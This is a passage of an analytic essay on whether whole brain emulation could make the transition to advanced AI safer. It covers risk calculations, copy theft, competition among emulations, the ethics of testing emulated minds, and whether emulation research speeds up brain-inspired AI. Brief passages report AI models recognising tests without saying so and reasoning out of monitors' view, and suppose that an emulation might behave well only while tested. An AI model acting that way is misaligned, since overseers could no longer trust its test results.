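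Even unimproved emulations might build a stronger AI. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, says that emulation is not a stable end state but might help people build safe AI. Bostrom saw a problem with this in *Superintelligence*. As Eth explains the argument, AI built from scratch will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so humanity must face the dangerous transition to such AI anyway. Developing emulations first would add another transition before it.

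Let *d* be the chance of catastrophe if people develop powerful AI without emulations, *e* the chance that emulations themselves cause one, and *d′* the chance of catastrophe when emulations help develop the AI. Developing emulations first is safer if

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *d′* < *d*.

If *d* were 20% and *e* were 5%, *d′* would have to be below about 15.8%, so emulations would have to cut the later risk by about a fifth to make up for the risk they added. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has good estimates of *d*, *e* or *d′*.

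Eth thinks emulations would reduce the later risk enough, because they could be cleverer than most people, think faster and work patiently on the problem. If such a team could not build a safe AI, Eth argues, ordinary humans would be even less likely to. That seems right for a team that wants to be careful and has time. Whether emulations would have that time depends on who owns them and who they compete with.

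### Theft and competition among copies

An emulation is a file, so a thief could copy it. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that the danger depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If people can enforce ownership of computing time, emulation looks comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation could destabilise relations between countries, since whoever stole enough of it could run a large workforce or army of copies.

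Security also determines whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but more dangerous if they can't. In 2014 they leaned towards the optimistic view and tentatively recommended open science and free software.

The evidence since then is mixed. Kumari reports that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so the same ability also helps defenders. A developer of emulations would have to decide whether to publish without knowing if attackers or defenders would benefit more. A mistake would be hard to undo, because nobody can recall a published method or a stolen emulation.

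Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If each emulation needed tens of thousands of chips, there would be few at first, and governments would have time to respond. If scientists solved the last scientific problem only after computing had become very cheap, the number of emulations could grow from one to millions almost at once. Eckersley and Sandberg also think, less firmly, that it may be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understand them, because more emulations would exist at the start. A larger initial group would presumably make it harder for one emulation or one owner to dominate.

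Competition could also undo the careful choice of whom to copy. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy in which renting an emulation costs less than employing a person. Owners would then copy whichever emulations earned the most, and Eth concedes that this selection would probably matter much more than any early preference for ethical people. Suppose two groups of emulations start at the same size, and each year owners double one group but increase the other, more scrupulous group by only 50%. After ten years, the first group will be about 18 times as large as the second.

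Profit would sometimes favour good character. According to Eth's summary, Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and sees weaker evidence that they would be more law-abiding and trustworthy. Employers value honest workers, but they mainly need workers to be honest with them, and a loyal employee may still help a company cut corners on safety. Eth acknowledges that fiercer competition could lead firms to treat safeguards in AI development as a luxury.

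Wages would also fall. If an emulation cost $2 an hour to run and could earn $10, owners would keep making copies until competition pushed the wage down to about $2. That would just cover an emulation's running costs, but biological people competing for the same jobs could not live on it. *Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives a more hopeful view, in which biological people would do well if they owned some investments, kept them safe from theft or manipulation, and did not multiply too fast. This might work for people who already own shares or land, but someone who lives on wages alone would need a government to provide an income.

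### Which is easier to inspect and test?

A language model and an emulation would both be software, so a researcher could pause either one, read every number in it, and run the same moment again. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains why this access isn't enough. Researchers could see all of a language model's neurons and connections, but for years they could not work out what most of them did. In 2023 they had some success by looking for combinations of neurons that stood for ideas. By 2025 they were disappointed with that method, because different teams' maps of the same model disagreed and the maps helped little with practical tasks such as detecting lies.

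Progress has resumed since then. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the snapshot from that description. A good reconstruction shows that the description kept much of the information, though some of its sentences may still be inaccurate. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented its situation as a test, but its output did not mention this.

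Single neurons have also turned out to be more useful than researchers thought. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained to do so. The interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the signals it sampled from neurons in the model Qwen3-32B had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes that finding but denies that it means researchers will soon solve interpretability.

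Anthropic's interpretability team is similarly cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, which has proved difficult, and now prioritises work that should improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text already help monitor the company's models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes will reveal less.

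Nothing comparable exists for emulations. Neuroscientists know roughly which brain regions handle vision, fear or planning, but they can't read a particular intention from the activity of individual neurons. A tool like Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' might work on an emulation, since researchers could record its activity while it talked and train a translator on the results. This would take a lot of running time on a far more expensive system, and the translator might have to be retrained for each person. Critics are therefore probably right that language models will be easier to inspect for some time, though they remain hard to understand.

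Emulations have one clear advantage in testing because people already understand how human motives work. If an emulated accountant hid money, investigators would suspect greed, debt or blackmail and know where to look. They might be less sure why an AI with unfamiliar goals had done the same thing.

Familiarity does not make people good at spotting lies, however. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed about 200 experiments and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An emulation could fake its answers in a psychiatric interview, as a living person can. Like a language model, it might also realize it was being tested and behave well until the test was over.

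### What would people owe an emulation?

Few people object today when researchers restart a language model thousands of times and place it in invented emergencies. An emulated human might count as a person, and doing the same to a person would be monstrous. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for animal emulations, under which researchers would treat a virtual mouse much as they should treat a living one. The principle would apply early, because any careful project would emulate animals before it scanned a human.

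The more closely an emulation resembles a person, the more reason there is to trust its character, but the stronger its claim to decent treatment. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, explore this conflict through a fictional emulation called Emma. A company builds her from scans of thousands of volunteers and corrects her by trial and error until she can think coherently. It then spends about 10 million subjective years shaping her goals and another 10 billion testing copies of her in virtual worlds.

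Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which this might wrong her.

| What the company does | The possible wrong |
|---|---|
| Makes her for its own purposes, foreseeing the harm to her | Creation |
| Deletes versions of her that it does not want | Destruction |
| Uses stress and fear to discourage unwanted thoughts | Infliction of suffering |
| Makes her believe that she has escaped | Deception |
| Erases beliefs that conflict with its aims | Brainwashing |
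| Monitors all her thoughts and actions | Surveillance |
| Sells her work without paying her | Exploitation |
| Keeps her in a secure facility | Confinement |
| Limits her abilities | Stunting |
| Gives her no vote, property or say in her treatment | Disenfranchisement |

Several of these are standard or proposed safety measures for AI. Deception is especially hard to give up, because a test reveals little about how a mind would behave in real life if the mind knows it is being tested. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay making such systems until they can meet these objections. They do not claim that Emma's treatment would be typical or that no ethical method is possible.

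Bradley and Saad argue that developers would still wrong Emma even if they gave her a great deal of pleasure to make up for the harm, just as a person who punches a colleague wrongs her even if he once helped her get a pay rise. Pleasure given to one copy also does nothing for another copy that the company has deleted.

The company might instead argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad object that if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear. They accept that the ethics of such races is difficult. The argument is more persuasive if a rival is clearly close and not bound by any agreement, but a company that is well ahead can't easily use it.

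Another proposal is to give Emma values that make her happy to serve. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagined a conscious spacecraft that joyfully dives into the sun because its makers designed it to want that. Bradley and Saad point out that nobody could build Emma with the right values from the start. She would acquire them through the long training that is in question, so her later approval could not justify that training. Emma should also be free to reconsider her values, and she might then withdraw her approval.

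Some people doubt that software can be conscious. Bradley and Saad reply that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would require a justification. The testing lasts 10 billion subjective years, so a 1% chance amounts to an expected 100 million years of possible mistreatment, or more than a million human lifetimes. Those totals depend on computing far cheaper than today's. With 2026 hardware, a company might test a few copies for a few years, and the expected harm would be much smaller, though still serious.

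The moral argument also applies to other AI. Bradley and Saad think that some near-term successors of today's language models may deserve moral consideration, because they could have several of the features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. Moral concerns therefore don't always favour language models over emulations. But an emulation would share the brain's causal organisation, so the evidence that it could suffer would be stronger, and developers would have less excuse for ignoring it.

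Sandberg, in a passage quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, argues that if it would be wrong to switch off a living person's life support, it would also be wrong to switch off that person's emulation. A faulty emulation might then become a permanent patient, running on expensive computers with no realistic hope of a cure. Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation might have rights but a life not worth living, or be unable to say what it wanted. Storing the file and restarting it later might be kinder than deleting it, but an emulation that nobody ever restarted would be little better off than a deleted one. Bradley and Saad add that keeping many back-ups creates more individuals who are owed care.

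Copying one willing adult might answer the objections better than assembling someone like Emma. The copy would start out coherent, so it would not need millions of years of correction, and the volunteer could agree to the tests before the scan. Psychologists already deceive volunteers in experiments if the volunteers agree to take part and learn the truth afterwards. Volunteers must also be free to leave, and every copy would need the same right. To respect that right, a laboratory would have to keep running any copy that refused further tests, for as long as that copy wanted to live.

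## Does emulation research lower or raise the risk from other AI?

Even if an emulation of a willing volunteer were trustworthy, the research needed to build it could change how dangerous other AI becomes. The effect is probably small while AI companies keep advancing quickly with their own methods. It could be much larger if those methods stalled, because brain research might then supply the missing ideas, or if governments halted other AI development long enough for someone to finish an emulation.

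### From emulation to brain-inspired AI

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he thinks emulation and brain-inspired AI are coupled, meaning that work on one tends to produce the other. In his 2014 article for The Conversation, he predicted that researchers would manage a crude emulation, with a distorted and only partly human mind, before they could copy a person faithfully. He expected their work to "spill over into neuromorphic AI" even before they had the crude emulation.

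Emulation research could help AI developers before it makes emulation possible, because a faithful copy needs every important part of the brain, while an AI developer needs only the useful parts. If neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns but not how deeper regions produce affection or guilt, they could not yet emulate a person, but a company could build the learning method into a machine and train it towards any goal.

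Bostrom ranks brain-inspired AI as the least safe of the three routes because its builders could succeed without understanding what they had made. He compares them to students who copy exam answers and learn less than those who work them out. Eth's J-shaped curve reflects two further reasons in Bostrom's book: brain-inspired AI would have a messier design than de novo AI, and it would lack the compassion an emulation might inherit.

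Someone who considers emulation the safest route might therefore still prefer to promote de novo AI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if emulation comes first, 20% if de novo AI does, and 35% if brain-inspired AI does. If a push for emulation succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise produces brain-inspired AI, the risk is

10% × *p* + 35% × (1 − *p*).

This is below 20% only if *p* is above 60%. These numbers are illustrations, and the result depends heavily on how much riskier brain-inspired AI is than de novo AI. If the risk from brain-inspired AI were 22%, *p* would only need to be above about 17%.

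That gap has probably shrunk since 2014, because today's de novo AI is not built from the first principles Bostrom had in mind. His exam comparison now fits language models too. Brain-inspired AI might still be harder to check if it kept learning after its tests, or if researchers' tools for inspecting language models did not work on it.

*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead presents brain-like AI as a solution to the safety problem. It counts faithful emulations, brain implants and coarse software models of brains as brain-like AI. Their safety should be judged separately, because a coarse model might reproduce a person's ability to plan without the feelings that restrain that person.

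### Eth's case for nanoscale probes

Eth accepts Bostrom's reasoning as a general rule but prefers to compare particular technologies. Eth would speed up one of them, nanoscale neural probes, which would be small enough to record activity inside synapses in a living brain. In 2017, Eth described them as not yet developed.

Much of the brain's work happens inside cells. Neurons compute in their branches as well as their cell bodies, and they use roughly ten common signalling chemicals and about 200 less common ones. Existing methods for observing this activity need dead tissue, lack the necessary resolution or follow only a few signals at a time. Eth therefore doubts that anyone could emulate a brain without the probes. But developers of brain-inspired AI could manage without them by filling each gap in the neuroscience with another algorithm that does the same job.

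The probes would also help brain-inspired AI catch up with de novo AI. Eth thinks this matters less than their effect on whether emulation or brain-inspired AI comes first, because those two will probably arrive close together and a small change in timing could reverse their order. For example, if brain-inspired AI were due in 2050 and emulation in 2052, and probes sped up brain-inspired AI by three years and emulation by six, emulation would arrive in 2046, a year before brain-inspired AI.

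But if emulation had been due in 2070, the same probes would bring it forward only to 2064. Brain-inspired AI would still come first, and it would arrive three years sooner than without the probes. A gap that large is plausible, since an AI developer might need only one good idea from the brain while emulation needs nearly everything. The current plan for emulation also relies mainly on dead tissue and laboratory experiments, which Eth doubted would be enough.

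*Superintelligence 27* warns about brittle arguments, and Eth's may be one. It requires that the probes are feasible, that emulation needs them, that brain-inspired AI does not, that the two would arrive at about the same time, and that emulation is safer. If each of these claims independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%.

The probes might be useful even if the argument fails. Eth suggests that they could improve the connections between brains and computers, letting an AI work as an extension of a person. *Digital people could make AI safer* similarly suggests that the neuroscience needed for emulation might lead to fast brain-computer links long before anyone copies a brain. Eth concedes that the speed of human thought would limit such a combined system, and that a separate AI would be faster.

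### The argument that emulation research does harm

Some critics go further than Bostrom and argue that emulation research is harmful by default, although they think a finished emulation would be very valuable. A full emulation has to get many things right, from the electrical behaviour of cells to the slow changes behind memory. Some of these are much easier than others, so for years before anyone completes a full emulation there will be partial ones, such as an accurate model of how one type of neuron changes over a week.

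AI developers could use these partial results, since they don't need the final product to be human. They have the money, computers and experience to turn a promising learning method into a working system. On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the emulation problem makes the world more dangerous, and most projects will stop in that range.

The critics consider several ways to avoid this:

- **Secrecy.** A closed project could keep its partial results to itself, but it would need many specialists for many years. People would leave, and even the news that a method worked would help others.
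- **Leaving out learning.** Researchers could copy only the brain's fast electrical signals. The result would be a frozen model that forms no lasting memories, and the critics doubt it would be more useful than a language model.
- **Filling gaps with machine learning.** Researchers could train the parts they do not understand until the whole model performs well. But many learning rules could perform well without being human ones. The model might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else.

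Machine learning is the most worrying of these because modellers already use it. Lappalainen and colleagues set the unknown values in their fly-vision network by training it on a task. This shortcut is reasonable for a fly, but in a human emulation it would weaken the main reason for trusting the copy.

The argument also assumes that partial results would help AI developers a lot. Neuroscience has contributed little to AI's recent progress, though the critics reply that brain emulation has not advanced far enough to offer much. Some investors do expect a payoff, since the company Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million to look for the brain's core learning algorithm.

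Supporters of emulation answer that AI companies are improving their systems quickly and hardly need help from emulation research. Critics respond that an emulation would protect people only if it could do something other AI could not. They argue that researchers would have put that ability into a computer before the emulation was complete, and that others could take it from there.

This reply works if the benefit comes from an emulation's abilities, but it is much weaker if the benefit comes from the emulation's character. An emulation could be no more capable than other AI and still be useful because people had good reason to trust its motives. In that case, its half-finished versions would give developers little they lacked. The same reasoning suggests that the harm shrinks as other AI improves, because fewer of the brain's abilities are left to copy.

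### Why brain mapping may be an exception

Others who share these worries about AI still favour connectomics, the mapping of a brain's wiring. They distinguish the parts of the brain that learn from experience, such as the cortex and cerebellum, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply innate drives such as hunger, pain and concern for other people. Developers of powerful AI would want to know how the cortex learns, while safety researchers would want to know how the hypothalamus and brainstem make people care about one another. If researchers understood the cortex first, people could build a powerful learner without knowing how to give it anything like compassion.

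A wiring map would probably help researchers understand the drives more than how the cortex learns. In the cortex, it would record what an animal has learned, much as a trained network's weights do, but show only indirectly how the learning happened. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex intensively. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand specialised groups of neurons, and by one supporter's estimate researchers characterise about ten a year, a rate at which the work would take centuries. A map would not identify the source of compassion by itself, but it could show researchers which groups to study first.

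Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that existing brain maps omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. Knowing how these circuits work might help engineers design reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour during training. Today's language models learn partly from people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which Marblestone and Payne argue seems to change the models' outward behaviour but not their internal drives. Nobody has yet shown that a circuit in the hypothalamus can be turned into a reward function that works for a language model. This might be easier for an AI that learned more as animals do.

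A finished map of the human brain could also shorten the period in which brain-inspired AI existed but emulation did not, because once scientists understood how the brain learns, they could start on an emulation without first spending years on a scan. Even supporters hope only that emulation would arrive at about the same time as other brain-like AI, or a year or two earlier with good secrecy and luck. Working out the chemistry that a wiring map leaves out could easily take that long.

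A related proposal is to improve scanning but hold back on better models of neurons, since an AI developer could use a good neuron model directly. One objection is that large collections of brain data could train AI systems, much as text does. So far the evidence favours the proposal, because networks that use brain recordings or fly wiring have shown gains only on small tasks. But no one can finish an emulation without the neuron models, so the proposal mainly postpones the riskier work.

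The critics accept that mapping is safer than other emulation research, but they note that a whole-brain map includes the cortex and that publishing one would make partial emulations easier to build. Mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem would avoid much of this problem, but it would give up the head start on emulation. The two sides also differ in how much acceleration they would accept. Those who mainly want to delay AGI reject almost any, while those who hope to solve alignment will accept a little in exchange for useful knowledge. Timing also limits the benefit, because one supporter's plan aims for a basic human map in about 2040 or 2050, later than many forecasts of AGI.

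### Safety tools that do not need an emulation

Neuroscience could also help with AI safety before anyone maps or emulates a whole brain, as Mineault and colleagues argued in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. Their proposals have advanced at very different rates.

| Proposal | Possible safety benefit | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to match brain recordings | Systems that are harder to fool | Gains in small image classifiers |
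| Use neuroscientists' methods to inspect AI | A view of what a network represents | In use, with mixed results |
| Infer the goals behind the brain's learning | Better reward functions | Mostly at the stage of ideas |
| Build detailed models of brains and bodies | A way to study how animals act safely | Partial models of worms and flies |

Inspecting AI systems is the safety use of brain research with the longest record. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe natural images using as few active units as possible, and its units came to resemble the simple cells of the visual cortex. The same principle, called sparse coding, is used in the 2023 method for finding concepts inside language models, though that method had disappointed many researchers by 2025. Even so, an idea from brain research reached AI safety laboratories without an emulation, although it took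 27 years.

These tools can make AI more capable too. Mineault and colleagues also propose designing AI systems around what scientists know of human thinking, and a design that learned from fewer examples would attract careless developers as well as careful ones. Methods for inspecting networks seem less risky in this respect, because they mainly produce information about existing systems.

### Would funding emulation bring AGI forward?

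*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* includes an estimate that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by a little less than a day:

0.03 × ($100 million ÷ $1.4 billion) × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The 0.03 is the share of AI progress that the author credits to neuroscience, and $1.4 billion is roughly a year's worldwide spending on the relevant kind of neuroscience. The date of AGI does not appear because its two effects cancel. If AGI were ten years away instead of five, neuroscience would have twice as many years of progress to speed up, but the $100 million would be half as large a share of the neuroscience done by then.

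The 3% comes from a tally of major advances in AI and a comparison of research budgets. Neuroscience influenced about 20% of the advances over the field's history, about 5% over the past 15 years, and almost none in the past five. The author settles on 3% as an average but thinks the most likely value is zero. A separate model, in which neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of producing a breakthrough worth five years of progress, gives 10%, which the author calls generous. With lower and higher values for both inputs, the estimate ranges from 0.2 to 4 days.

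The spending figure is uncertain. Elsewhere the essay gives yearly totals for basic or relevant neuroscience from $0.5 billion to $4 billion, which would change the answer to about 2.2 days at the low end of spending and 0.3 days at the high end. None of these corrections would raise the answer to months.

A more serious problem is that the calculation treats emulation funding as average neuroscience funding. Critics of emulation research would reject this assumption, because an emulation project sets out to reproduce the processes that make people intelligent. If $100 million had even a 1% chance of finding something that brought AGI forward by five years, the expected speedup would be about 18 days. Nobody knows whether 1% is too high or too low, so the one-day figure is best read as an estimate for ordinary brain research.

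### When an emulation could arrive in time

Emulations will probably arrive after AGI and cost thousands of dollars an hour to run, so they would have little influence while other AI kept improving. They could matter if governments halted development of other AI long enough for people to build emulations and use them to work on safety.

The essay's author tests how much early funding would help in that case. Suppose a pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. The chance that it lasts *T* months is then about *e*^(−*hT*). If funding lets emulation arrive at month *T* instead of *D* months later, it helps only if the pause survives to month *T* and collapses within the next *D* months. For small *D*, the probability of this is about

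*h* × *D* × *e*^(−*hT*).

Raising *h* makes a collapse during those *D* months more likely, but it also makes the pause less likely to last that long. The two effects balance when *h* = 1/*T*, which gives a maximum of *D*/(*eT*). The author assumes that an emulation would take 12 months to build with help from AGI-level systems, and that spending $100 million beforehand would save 0.3 months, or about nine days.

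| Monthly chance of collapse | Chance the pause lasts 12 months | Chance that arriving 0.3 months sooner helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 0.27% |
| 8.3% (one in 12) | 37% | 0.92% |
| 30% | 3% | 0.25% |

Funding therefore helps at most 0.9% of the time. In a very stable pause, emulations arrive in time anyway, and in a very unstable one they arrive too late either way. The author lowers the figure to 0.3%, since the pause is unlikely to have exactly the worst level of stability. The author then assumes a 1% chance that emulations are useful and the world agrees to a pause, and supposes that having emulations in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points:

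0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

On these assumptions, spending $100 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three in a million. The 1% and the ten points are guesses, and the estimate is proportional to each.

The nine days that early funding would save matter just as much. The saving is so small because the author expects AI to redo most of the earlier work, and because the slowest remaining step, learning how neurons change, needs abilities close to AGI. If early funding saved three months instead, the maximum would be about 8%.

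The 12-month estimate depends on when the pause begins. If governments stopped AI before it could do most of the research, emulation might take 20 years, and early work would be harder to replace. Saving one of those years would help at most 1.8% of the time, and that maximum assumes a pause expected to last 20 years.

Partial results would also be most dangerous during a pause. With large training runs halted, a new learning method from brain research could matter far more than it does now, and a small group might be able to test it without a large data centre. That would make the pause harder to maintain. In the most favourable case in the table, raising the pause's monthly chance of collapse from 8.3% to about 8.5% would cancel the benefit of arriving nine days sooner.
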